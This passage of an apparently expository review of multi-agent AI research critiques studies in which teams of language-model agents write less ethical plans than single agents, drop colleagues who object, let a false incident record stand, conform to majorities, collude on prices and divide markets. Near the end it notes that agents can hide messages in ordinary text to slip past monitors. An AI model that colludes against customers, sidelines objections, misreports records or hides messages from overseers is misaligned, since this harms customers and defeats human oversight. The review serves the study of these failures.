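The code put the articles most likely to be false at the top. As a result, 44 of the 50 recommendations contained misinformation, and they got 4.1 million views.

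Shen and colleagues use this case to show how splitting a task can produce misaligned results. It supports that point, but it doesn't show agents sacrificing ethics for profit, because the team's formula contains no estimate of views. The agent may have misunderstood what the list was for, since the ranking would make sense for human moderators, who would want to check the most suspicious articles first. The team then got a high business score by accident, because the researchers had given false articles more views.

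If agents knowingly chose profit over accuracy, developers would need to change how the models weigh the two. But developers could prevent this kind of misunderstanding by giving every coder the full instructions, or by running a simple test that counts the false articles in the output.

### Objections that don't reach the proposal

Shen and colleagues also found that agents who ignored the ethical problems often didn't respond to other agents who raised them. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and continued without them. The communication director then received material mainly from agents willing to do the work, and so was less likely to refuse.

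The paper illustrates ignored objections with another response to the bank's request. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but the final proposal still recommended loans with low introductory rates and features that would extend repayment. The proposal scored 6.2 out of 7 for business and 1.6 for ethics. However, this team's prompts had been altered to make the agents ignore ethical considerations, so the example doesn't show how an ordinary team handles objections.

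The problem was milder in the ordinary team described above. Its agents also raised concerns, and the proposal responded with the paperwork for regulators, which would reduce the bank's legal risk without protecting borrowers. An agent that receives a questionable plan from another agent tends to add a caveat instead of rejecting it. Shen and colleagues think this happens because training makes agents helpful to each other as well as to users.

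*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), a review of recent safety research, calls the scores somewhat artificial because the tasks have a built-in temptation and a model judges the ethics. It finds the emails in which agents excluded an objector harder to dismiss. The emails are indeed more direct evidence of a group process than the scores, but the paper doesn't report how often agents excluded objectors.

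### Review by other agents

Having agents check each other's work is an obvious remedy. Shen and colleagues list experiments in which simple review steps failed to close the gap among their paper's contributions. But they don't describe these experiments or report their results, even in the appendix, and their conclusion leaves the study of remedies to future work.

In one news run, a coder on the software team received no instructions about misinformation, devised a strategy that maximised it, and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague approved the strategy without mentioning that it conflicted with the more balanced algorithm the colleague had written for another part of the program. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved work that passed.

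These reviewers had narrow tasks of their own and used the same model as the agents whose work they reviewed, so they may have overlooked the same problems. A reviewer with the full instructions and the explicit job of checking for harm might do better, but the approval step didn't include one.

### A newer model and models from OpenAI

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months after Opus 4.1. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on the scale from 0 to 1.

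| Task | Score | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Business | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Consultancy | Ethics | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News | Business | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| News | Ethics | −0.142 | No significant change |
| Sepsis | Business | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| Sepsis | Ethics | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents almost disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task, and so did the teams' business advantage. In the consultancy, Opus 4.5 teams scored about 0.50 higher on ethics and about 0.58 lower on business than Opus 4.1 teams. The Opus 4.1 teams may therefore have been more effective largely because they were willing to write plans that Opus 4.5 teams avoided.

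The gap between teams and single agents persisted only in the news task. Single Opus 4.5 agents scored 0.213 higher on ethics than single Opus 4.1 agents, and teams improved by about as much. If the gap was still 0.142, a team of Opus 4.5 agents recommended less misinformation than a single Opus 4.1 agent. The choice of model mattered more here than the choice between a team and a single agent.

Shen and colleagues hypothesize that Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 more safety training for work as an agent, since it had tested the model specifically for such work, especially with email. That could explain the consultancy result, because the consultants work by email. Although the average gap was small, a few Opus 4.5 teams still had very low ethics scores in the tasks about an election campaign and a car factory.

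The evidence from the other three models is mixed:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.** The main text reports gaps about as large as for Opus 4.1. But the appendix describes similar business scores for teams and single agents with ordinary prompts, and notably lower ethics scores for teams when the prompts told agents to ignore ethics. This is weaker evidence about ordinary teams.
- **GPT-4.1.** Teams and single agents both had low ethics scores, and single agents were at least as effective. Shen and colleagues think this is because OpenAI didn't train the model on guidelines like Claude's.
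- **GPT-5-mini.** Single agents were often more effective, because agents in the teams failed to send emails or formatted them incorrectly. A team that can't exchange messages reveals little about how cooperation affects ethics.

All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently to colleagues' objections.

Shen and colleagues also tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and various reporting lines. The structure made little difference. The share of agents prompted to ignore ethics mattered more, and adding even a few of them to an ordinary team lowered its ethics score without a proportional gain for the business.

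The revised paper reflects these limits. The version listed for the ICLR 2026 conference is titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and its abstract reports the result "across all settings". The revision changed "are" to "can be" in the title, and claims only that in some realistic situations a model follows its guidelines alone but not in a team.

### Unequal compute

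Shen and colleagues did not match compute between teams and single agents, and they report no token counts. They gave the single coder more iterations because it had to write the whole program, but they don't say how many, and the number of tokens per iteration can vary widely. In the consultancy, the single agent writes one answer, while each team member writes in every round.

More compute could have changed the single agent's behaviour in the sepsis task. With Opus 4.5, 45 of the single agents' programs used a simple prompt without worked examples, and these programs tended to treat every patient. In 38 of the teams' programs, the prompt included example patients, which made it possible to treat some patients and discharge others. A single agent with a team's budget might also have replaced its first working solution. That would have lowered its costs but probably made it miss more cases,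 narrowing the ethics gap.

The results for different team sizes offer a rough check on this explanation. If the additional compute caused the whole decline in ethics scores, the largest teams would probably have scored lowest. With Opus 4.1, software teams of two, four and eight agents all scored between about 0.75 and 0.85 on ethics, while single agents scored about 0.95. With Opus 4.5, though, ethics scores fell as the number of agents rose from one to eight. Larger teams don't necessarily use proportionally more tokens, so neither pattern is conclusive.

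In the consultancy, the number of attempts may matter more than their length. Suppose an agent refuses the bank's request 60% of the time. If six agents receive the request separately, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. A client that accepts any plan would therefore get one about 95% of the time, even if the agents never communicated. A client that picked the most profitable of the six answers would also tend to get a less ethical plan than a single attempt would produce.

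A team that drops agents who refuse and continues with the rest makes a similar selection. Shen and colleagues didn't run isolated agents, which are needed to separate this effect from the effect of communication. Another useful baseline would be a single agent that revises its proposal until it has used as many tokens as the team. If its ethics score also fell with each revision, repeated work on the business goal would explain part of the gap.

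A company choosing between these systems can still use the results, because it would deploy them with their actual budgets. With Opus 4.1, it would get more harmful proposals from the team than from the single agent, whatever the cause. The missing comparisons matter for deciding whether to restrict communication, give every agent the full instructions, or limit how long any system can keep optimising a business goal.

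### Two smaller simulations

In a small pilot, participants in a research fellowship had simulated robots controlled by Claude Sonnet 4 care for ten survivors of a plane crash on a desert island. They ran the simulation three times with a single agent and three times with a team of three. The single agent took command, and nearly 70% of its actions involved leading the group. It appointed a second-in-command and gave orders without asking for consent. The team left some decisions to the survivors, such as who should get water first, but its agents often duplicated work and contradicted each other about who was still alive.

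The single agent sometimes respected people's choices less than the team did, perhaps because the prompt told agents to act instead of seeking agreement. Some of the team's contradictions probably came from the model that narrated events separately to each agent. The pilot had six runs and no matched compute budgets, so it can't show which arrangement is safer, but it shows that the answer can depend on which kind of misconduct a study counts.

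Rohit Krishnan's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* simulated a service company after an outage at an important customer. An internal decision to hold an approval had partly caused the outage. Five agents had separate roles, such as finance, engineering and legal compliance. The company owed the customer a credit and a review if the outage lasted too long, and a clock in the billing system tracked the time.

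The finance agent's report mentioned the timing of a release but not the decision behind it. Engineering based its account on that report, and operations updated the official record from engineering's account. By the sixth round, the company's explanation no longer mentioned the decision. The billing system showed the clock as stopped, although the outage had already passed the limit. All five agents had received decisive evidence in the fifth round but wrote five more reports without correcting the record.

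A single agent given the same scenario and random seeds kept the record accurate. The comparison is suggestive, but Krishnan doesn't report the number of runs, the models or the number of tokens each system used. He also tried several scenarios in which the team behaved properly before finding ones in which it failed. This selection makes single agents look better, so the result shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

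Some of the unsuccessful scenarios gave the agents the raw evidence early or told them to revise outdated explanations, and the record stayed accurate. In several others, all the agents could read the same memo and behaved like a group editing a single document. This suggests that the false record arose because each agent worked from a colleague's shortened account. Krishnan proposes giving one agent the job of maintaining the record but hasn't tested whether that would prevent the failure.

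## Conformity and the effect of group size

In Krishnan's simulated company, a false record survived because each agent built on a colleague's account. Agents can also make the same bad choice when none has passed on anything false. They may copy each other, so that a small early majority grows until everyone agrees. They may also act alike without exchanging messages, because they are copies of one model in similar situations. Cutting off messages would prevent the copying, but it wouldn't help with agents that start out alike.

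### A game with two words

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied copying with a naming game. Two randomly chosen members of a group each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each then sees the other's word and remembers its last five encounters. The prompt doesn't mention a group, yet nearly all groups eventually settled on a single word.

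The study covered eleven word pairs and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. All agents in a group used the same model. Querying a model for every choice would have been too expensive in groups of thousands. But an agent's memory has only 1,365 possible states, so the researchers recorded how likely the model was to pick each word in each state and simulated the games from those probabilities. The simulations closely matched games with live models.

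Flint and colleagues compared an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word its group settled on. In groups of 24, interaction had three different effects:

- **It magnified a bias.** Llama and GPT-4o agents that leaned toward "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose "Mexican" even more often.
- **It created a bias.** Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favored "African".
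- **It reversed a bias.** Agents that initially preferred "straight" to "gay" formed groups that mostly settled on "gay". With Llama, this happened only in groups of six or more.

The words don't refer to anything in the game, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would treat people. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a departure from the agents' own initial preferences, not from human values.

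The size of the group mattered a great deal. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose as follows:

| Agents in the group | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose "African" | 59.9% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 100% |

Increasing the group from 3 agents to 10 added 12 percentage points, while increasing it from 100 to 1,000 added only 2. The outcome became certain at sizes ranging from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White". A test with a few agents can therefore make the outcome look nearly random when a large group would choose the same word every time.

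Agents with no initial preference can still produce a biased group, because they are neutral only while their memories are empty. Suppose an agent that has just failed to match its partner picks "African" 55% of the time. Asking it for its first choice would not reveal this, but in a group every mismatch shifts choices slightly toward "African".

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues describe the process with an equation:

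dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k. The product xᵢxⱼ is the chance that an agent in state i meets one in state j, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that the first agent leaves the encounter in state k. The double sum therefore gives the share of agents that enter state k, and −xₖ subtracts the share that leave it. The equation contains no randomness, so a group that starts with empty memories always reaches the same outcome, which in most cases is agreement on one particular word. For two Llama word pairs, however, large groups often failed to agree at all.

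Chance can still determine the outcome in small groups. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had GPT-4o agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat". Groups of 8 agents reached different choices from run to run, but groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". One message changes the average opinion of a large group very little. Tanaka estimates that the number of rounds needed to reach agreement by chance alone grows in proportion to group size. Flint and colleagues found that when a bias drives agreement, the typical time to reach it grows only logarithmically with group size. In a large group, a weak bias therefore produces agreement sooner than chance would.

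### When a majority traps the group

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) used opinions instead of words. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions, such as gun control versus gun rights and coffee versus tea, usually in groups of 50 agents. At each step, one randomly chosen agent read a list of all the other agents' opinions and stated which of the two positions it supported. It saw no arguments and did not remember its own earlier opinion.

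Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B, so m is 1 if all support A and −1 if all support B. The probability that an agent chooses A is then approximately

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures the pull of the majority, and h measures the agent's own bias toward A.

Take β = 2 and h = 0.1 as an illustration. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. If 90% of the group supports B, the same agent chooses A only 6% of the time. The group's opinion stops changing on average when

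m = tanh[β(m + h)]

With these values, the group can settle with 99% of agents supporting A or with about 3% supporting A. If support for A starts well below the dividing line of 40%, the group moves to near-unanimous support for B, even though every agent leans toward A. De Marzo and colleagues call this a stable misaligned state. It persists because an agent that considers changing its mind sees almost everyone else supporting B.

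Such a state is possible only if β is greater than 1 and the bias, in either direction, is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. An agent with that bias would choose A 74% of the time in an evenly divided group, so the majority can override even a fairly strong preference.

Gemma 3 27B behaved this way when its agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly divided consistently settled on self-identification, but when 45 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, virtually all groups stayed with it. When choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels, however, groups always ended up supporting renewable energy. According to the formula, a misaligned state was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash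 and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues then started groups of each model on the wrong side of 20 randomly chosen pairs. The formula correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed there from those on which they recovered.

A minority of stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, can also tip a group that starts on its preferred side. In the illustration above, a group of 50 that supports A would switch to B once about 15 stubborn supporters of B joined it, and would stay with B after they left. In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the opinion of 50 Gemma agents on the gender question. On renewable energy, however, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues report that a minority of less than 10% is enough for some opinion pairs.

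The researchers describe the agents as individually aligned, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports, because they estimated h from agents that could see other agents' opinions, not from agents that answered alone. An agent that sees only a list of opinions also has little reason to resist the majority, and the researchers turned off or minimized reasoning in the models that offer it. Agents that could ask for arguments or check facts might conform less.

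Larger groups may be more vulnerable to conformity. In tests with up to 500 agents, the majority's influence on agents stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. More capable models also tended to follow the majority more closely.

### The same choice without a message

Agents can make the same choice without influencing each other. In an early version of Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Such coincidences are harmless until the agents share something, such as a code repository where two branches can't have the same name.

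In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,000 requests. That ratio probably exaggerates the damage, because many of the requests must have been repeats and Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted. Similarity between the agents may not be the only cause. Any agent gains an advantage by asking more often than the others, so agents running different models might have flooded the queue too.

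Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total reward. They could send messages, so it's unclear whether they copied each other or reasoned alike. Identical agents have also matched each other's prices after losing every direct way to communicate.

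Anthropic presents these cases as observations and gives no control group for them. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, measured the cost of similar choices more precisely. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two roads every day without exchanging messages. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes when all 50 agents used it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent knew its own recent travel times. The researchers varied what else the agents learned:

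| Daily announcement | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same, with a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 minutes |

If every agent had chosen its road by flipping a coin, the average trip would have taken 60.8 minutes. Without an announcement, almost all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth between the two. With the warning, about 96% of them stayed on the crowded road, apparently because each expected the others to leave. When 47 agents used one road and 3 the other, a trip on the crowded road took 95 minutes, and an agent that switched while the others stayed would have needed only 26. The agents made the same number of decisions in every condition, so extra model calls can't explain the differences.

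Groups of 20 people who received the same warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people usually followed the tip and others avoided it, and this variety may have kept the roads balanced. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) likewise found that model agents competing for a limited resource coordinated no better than people or simple programs.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini but did not reliably prevent crowding. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini's average travel time fell from about 92 minutes without reasoning to between 70 and 75 minutes with reasoning. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning.

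### Mixed models, different contexts and shared forums

In a naming game, mixing different models mostly changed which model set the convention rather than preventing conformity. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, put a large, a medium and a small model from the same family into groups of 24 agents. Agents running the same model started with the same meaningless label in memory, and each model had a different label. In all seven families, groups most often adopted the strongest model's label. When the three models were of similar size but from different families, groups adopted their labels 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which is close to chance.

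The other models in a mixed group might therefore adopt a strong model's habits, although the experiment tested only meaningless labels. Mixing models also helps less when they share biases. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models leaned the same way across their opinion pairs.

Ezaki and colleagues did not test a mix of models on the roads, but their results allow a rough estimate. With the warning, 4% of GPT-5.4 mini agents and 13% each of the Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents chose the less crowded road. If each model kept its average behaviour in an equal mix, about 90% of the agents would still choose the crowded road, and the average trip would take at least 86 minutes, which is better than 95 but far from 60.

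Different contexts help only if they lead to different decisions. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test agents because they will have different backgrounds. But Ezaki's agents had different travel histories and slightly different attitudes to lost time, and they still crowded onto one road. Giving them different information worked better. In groups of 20 where unwarned agents saw only yesterday's travel times, warning five agents reduced the average trip from 71 minutes to 65, while warning all 20 raised it to 95.

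Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on branch names or take turns in a queue. But when Anthropic asked agents that could communicate to each build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. A forum also shows every agent what the majority thinks, and De Marzo's groups became trapped under that condition. Using a forum to assign different tasks is probably safer than using it to collect opinions before the agents have formed their own.

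### Would isolated agents do the same?

None of the studies of copying includes isolated agents with the same total compute budget, but for the naming game we can work out much of what that comparison would show. Voting alone can magnify a bias, just as it can raise accuracy. If 101 isolated agents each chose one word 60% of the time, a majority vote would select that word about 98% of the time.

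If 1,000 isolated GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", about half would pick each word and luck would decide the vote. The interacting agents chose "African" every time, so interaction would have created that bias. If the isolated agents preferred "straight", a larger vote would make that result more certain, whereas interaction reversed it. A larger compute budget for the isolated agents would not remove these differences as long as they kept answering with empty memories. A stricter test would give them memories of the same length with equal numbers of both words, so that both groups read similar prompts and made the same number of choices.

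In De Marzo's experiment, a single agent already tends to conform. The researchers point out that someone could change one agent's answer by showing it a made-up list of opinions. In a real group, the majority can also sustain itself after the agents that created it have left.

The agents would still make similar choices if all messages were removed, because those choices never depended on the messages. To measure the harm, an experimenter would also have to give each agent separate resources. Thirty agents with a repository each could all use the name "mvp-game-loop" without a conflict, and a single agent with the whole budget would not compete with copies of itself for a place in the queue.

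## Collusion and sabotage between agents with separate goals

Agents that work for different companies or users often have conflicting goals. Agents for rival sellers may cooperate when customers need them to compete, and agents with incompatible instructions may work against each other when they should stop and ask someone. In their taxonomy, Hammond and colleagues call the first failure collusion and the second conflict.

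### Why rivals gain from a joint price

Suppose four sellers each buy a product at 10. In every round, customers buy 100 units from whoever is cheapest, at any price up to 20. If all four charge 16, each sells 25 units and makes a profit of 150. A seller that drops its price to 15.99 sells all 100 units and makes a profit of 599. The others then have the same reason to undercut it, and the price falls toward 10, where nobody makes a profit.

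If all four charge 20 instead, they earn 1,000 together, or 250 each. A seller that undercuts them slightly earns almost 1,000 in that round. But if the others respond by charging 10 from then on, it earns nothing afterwards. Whether undercutting pays depends on the seller's discount factor δ, which is how much it values a profit of 1 in the next round compared with a profit of 1 now. Keeping to the joint price is worth

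250 + 250δ + 250δ² + … = 250 / (1 − δ)

This is at least 1,000 if δ is at least 0.75, or 1 − 1/4. With n sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so a joint price gets harder to sustain as sellers are added. Eight sellers, for example, need a discount factor of at least 0.875. In theory, the joint price also fails if the sellers know which round is the last. Nobody can punish undercutting in the last round because no rounds follow it, so everyone undercuts. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

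A collusion index shows how close sellers come to the joint maximum:

index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

At a price of 16, the four sellers together earn 600. Competitive profit is 0 and monopoly profit is 1,000, so the index is 0.6.

A single agent running all four shops would charge 20 and score 1 without colluding with anyone, while an agent running one shop couldn't raise the market price alone because its customers would go elsewhere. Giving one agent the whole group's compute wouldn't change either fact, so we learn little about collusion from the equal-compute comparison used for performance. We learn more by comparing the sellers with the competitive price, with sellers that can't communicate, or with sellers whose rivals are simple programs.

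### Price floors by the third round

Anthropic ran a pricing game of this kind in its August 2026 study of groups. Three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round. One wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

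Anthropic then removed all direct communication between the agents. They could still see each other's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it doesn't report the prices, customer demand or number of runs, so we can't calculate a collusion index for either version. If the agents that couldn't communicate directly all charged 10.01, their prices matched because they were competing.

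The agreement on price floors is stronger evidence, because the agents stated what they were doing. It also shows that a model told to maximise its own profit can still cooperate with its rivals. Anthropic reports no token counts and no comparison with a single seller or with programmed rivals. A larger token budget for each seller would probably not have prevented the agreement, which took only three rounds.

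### Two sellers that exchanged no messages

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) examined the case without messages in much more detail. In each of 300 periods, two GPT-4 agents set their prices. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not suggest cooperation or reveal that the rival was also a language model.

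The two products differed slightly, so the seller with the lower price gained customers without taking all of them. Under the study's demand formula, two competing sellers with a unit cost of 1 would each charge about 1.47 and earn 22.3 per period. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 33.7 from each. If both sellers charged 1.70, roughly halfway between those prices, they would earn 30.4 each, which gives a collusion index of 0.71. Sellers can therefore capture most of the extra profit from monopoly at prices well below the monopoly price.

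Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermines profit. The other encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, and profits were close to a monopolist's. In some of these runs, prices exceeded the monopoly price, which reduces the sellers' profit as well as hurting their customers. When the researchers asked, agents with the first prompt also knew that a lower price sells more, so they probably already had the information in the second prompt.

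To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers searched 88,419 sentences from the agents' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers also restarted runs from earlier points and replaced an agent's plan with a single sentence. Sentences that advised against a price war raised the next price by 0.039 on average, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both kinds of replacement also erased the agent's other notes, so the difference must come from the sentences themselves.

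The agents also responded to each other's prices. With the profit-focused prompt, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller was associated with a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next period, and the effect faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

The punishment was weak, though. By the demand formula, a seller that permanently cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.66 would raise its profit from 33.7 to about 39 per period, even after the average response the study measured. A cut that large might have provoked a stronger response than the ordinary price changes on which the estimate was based. But the price war the agents warned of in their plans might not have followed.

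The main result also held when the two sellers used different algorithms and when they used GPT-5.2, a much newer model. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this result. Fish and colleagues did test models as sole sellers, but only to select one that could set prices competently. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

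### When matching prices is collusion

Fish and colleagues count learning algorithms as colluding whenever they produce prices above the competitive level without being designed to, even if the agents don't cooperate at all.

High prices can persist without an agreement because each seller expects the others to match any cut. If the four sellers in the example charge 16 and one drops to 15, the others can drop to 15 at once. Each then earns 125 per round instead of 150, so the cut doesn't pay. If the agents match cuts to discourage them, they are colluding in substance, even though they have exchanged no messages or promises. A seller that matches its cheapest rival only to keep its customers would behave the same way.

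Agents may also charge high prices because they haven't tried lower prices for long enough to learn that these are profitable. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research that attributes some apparent collusion between algorithms to such poor exploration. They also note that pricing algorithms make the evidence courts use to distinguish an agreement from parallel conduct less clear.

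An experimenter could separate these explanations by replacing one seller with a program that always charges 16. If the remaining agent undercuts the program once it learns that no retaliation follows, its earlier high price depended on how it expected its rival to respond. If the agent never tries a lower price, it has failed to explore and would probably overcharge against any rival.

Customers pay 16 in every case, but the remedies differ. Removing a private channel can prevent an explicit agreement, but it does not stop agents from responding to public prices. Hiding those prices would also make it harder for customers to compare offers. Agents that explore too little may only need different instructions, as the different results from Fish and colleagues' two prompts suggest.

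### Dividing a market, with and without fines

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing the products among themselves. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules could prevent this in a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms made the same two products, and each could make one of them more cheaply than the other firm could.

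The test builds on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents quickly divided such a market without exchanging messages. Each firm typically made about 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other. The production costs were 40 and 50 per unit, and the price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. From these figures we can compare the agents' typical pattern with two benchmarks:

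| | Units from the cheaper firm | Units from the other firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| One owner of both firms | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |
| Typical pattern of the agents | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 |

The agents specialised far more than competing firms would. But they produced more, so their customers paid less than under competition, and their collusion index was about zero. Market division is therefore a doubtful measure of harm in this setting, because some specialisation is efficient when each firm has a product it can make more cheaply.

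Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues nevertheless measured collusion by specialisation and by the concentration of each market in one firm's hands. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the others, with 90 runs under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| A written ban in the prompt | 44.4% |
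| Monitoring with warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with it than without it. Enforced sanctions reduced market division in all six pairings. Pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model.

The researchers explain the effect of sanctions with a condition for deterrence:

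p × S ≥ gain from collusion

Here p is the chance that evidence of collusion triggers a sanction, and S is the expected loss from that sanction. In the benchmark table, perfect collusion earns each firm 356 more per round than competition. The lowest fine took 35% of a round's profit, or 630 from a firm that earns 1,800. That fine alone would deter collusion only if the chance of receiving it were at least 56%, but repeated violations raised the fine to 75% and then 100%.

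The 90 runs produced 427 fines, and 81 runs had at least one warning, fine or suspension. The monitoring software looked for specialisation and concentration, the same two measures that determined whether a run counted as severely collusive. The experiment therefore shows that agents respond to fines for dividing a market, but not that customers got lower prices.

The reported profits add to this doubt. Without rules, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, less than competing firms would earn in 28 rounds. The agents could see a moving window of the last 30 rounds, so the runs probably lasted more than 30 rounds. If they did, the supposedly collusive firms earned less than competing firms would have.

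One firm can specialise on its own, but it can't stop its rival from making the same product. The researchers compared the agents with a calculated competitive outcome and did not run a single-agent condition. Replacing one firm with a program that always produces the competitive quantities would show how much an agent specialises when its rival isn't cooperating.

### Private deals inside a cooperative team

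Collusion can also occur in a team that is supposed to cooperate, if some members favour each other at the expense of the rest. The auditing framework of Nakamura and colleagues (first released in February 2026), which was described earlier for its private-channel test, measures this by the team's regret, the best possible team score minus the score the team achieved. The researchers use tasks where these scores are known, such as assigning software jobs to the engineers best suited to them. If the best assignment is worth 100 points and the team gets 92, its regret is 8.

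A team that simply makes poor choices also has high regret, so the researchers separately calculate how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. If the two agents with a private channel could each have earned 1 more point on average, and the other agents 4 more, the pair's advantage is the difference, 3 points.

Comparing runs of the same tasks with and without the private channel further weakens the claim that most models collude without being told to. Across 19 models, the channel raised the language-model judge's rating of collusion by 0.51 points on a 0-to-5 scale. The channel also raised the pair's advantage by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the effect on what the agents did may well be zero. One model, GPT-4.1 mini, showed a gain in a larger test, but the researchers chose it because it had looked collusive in the first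 test.

Some of the private messages that raised the ratings were probably harmless. In a published example, one agent tells the other which job it is taking and suggests they avoid duplicating work. Three people who rated 36 conversations agreed with the judge about as much as they agreed with each other, but all of them rated conversations rather than actions.

The researchers call the unexecuted plans mentioned earlier "collusion on paper". To test whether the plans went unexecuted because other agents had already taken the best jobs, they let two colluding agents running the model Kimi K2 choose first. The pair still gained little and passed up better choices that were available.

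The damage a coalition could do also depended on its members' powers. In a simulated hospital, some agents had instructions to lower the team's score even at their own expense. The team's regret was measured from 0 for the best possible result to 1 for the worst. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies raised regret to between 0.16 and 0.30, compared with less than 0.1 for an ordinary team. Coalitions of department heads generally did less harm because they had fewer ways to affect the other agents.

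A single agent that assigned every job itself would have no partner to favour. But the agent in charge of supplies might do similar damage without a partner, so a run with one saboteur would show how much the coalition adds. The pair's extra messages probably used more compute.

Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel reduced collusion significantly. But agents can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads every channel may still miss some agreements.

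### Offering an agent an unfair advantage

Nakamura and colleagues gave their agents a private channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would choose to have one. They offered each agent either a secret channel to one other player or a secret hint on how the pair could win. In the standard offer, they told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. An agent that accepted had to pick a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner accepted too.

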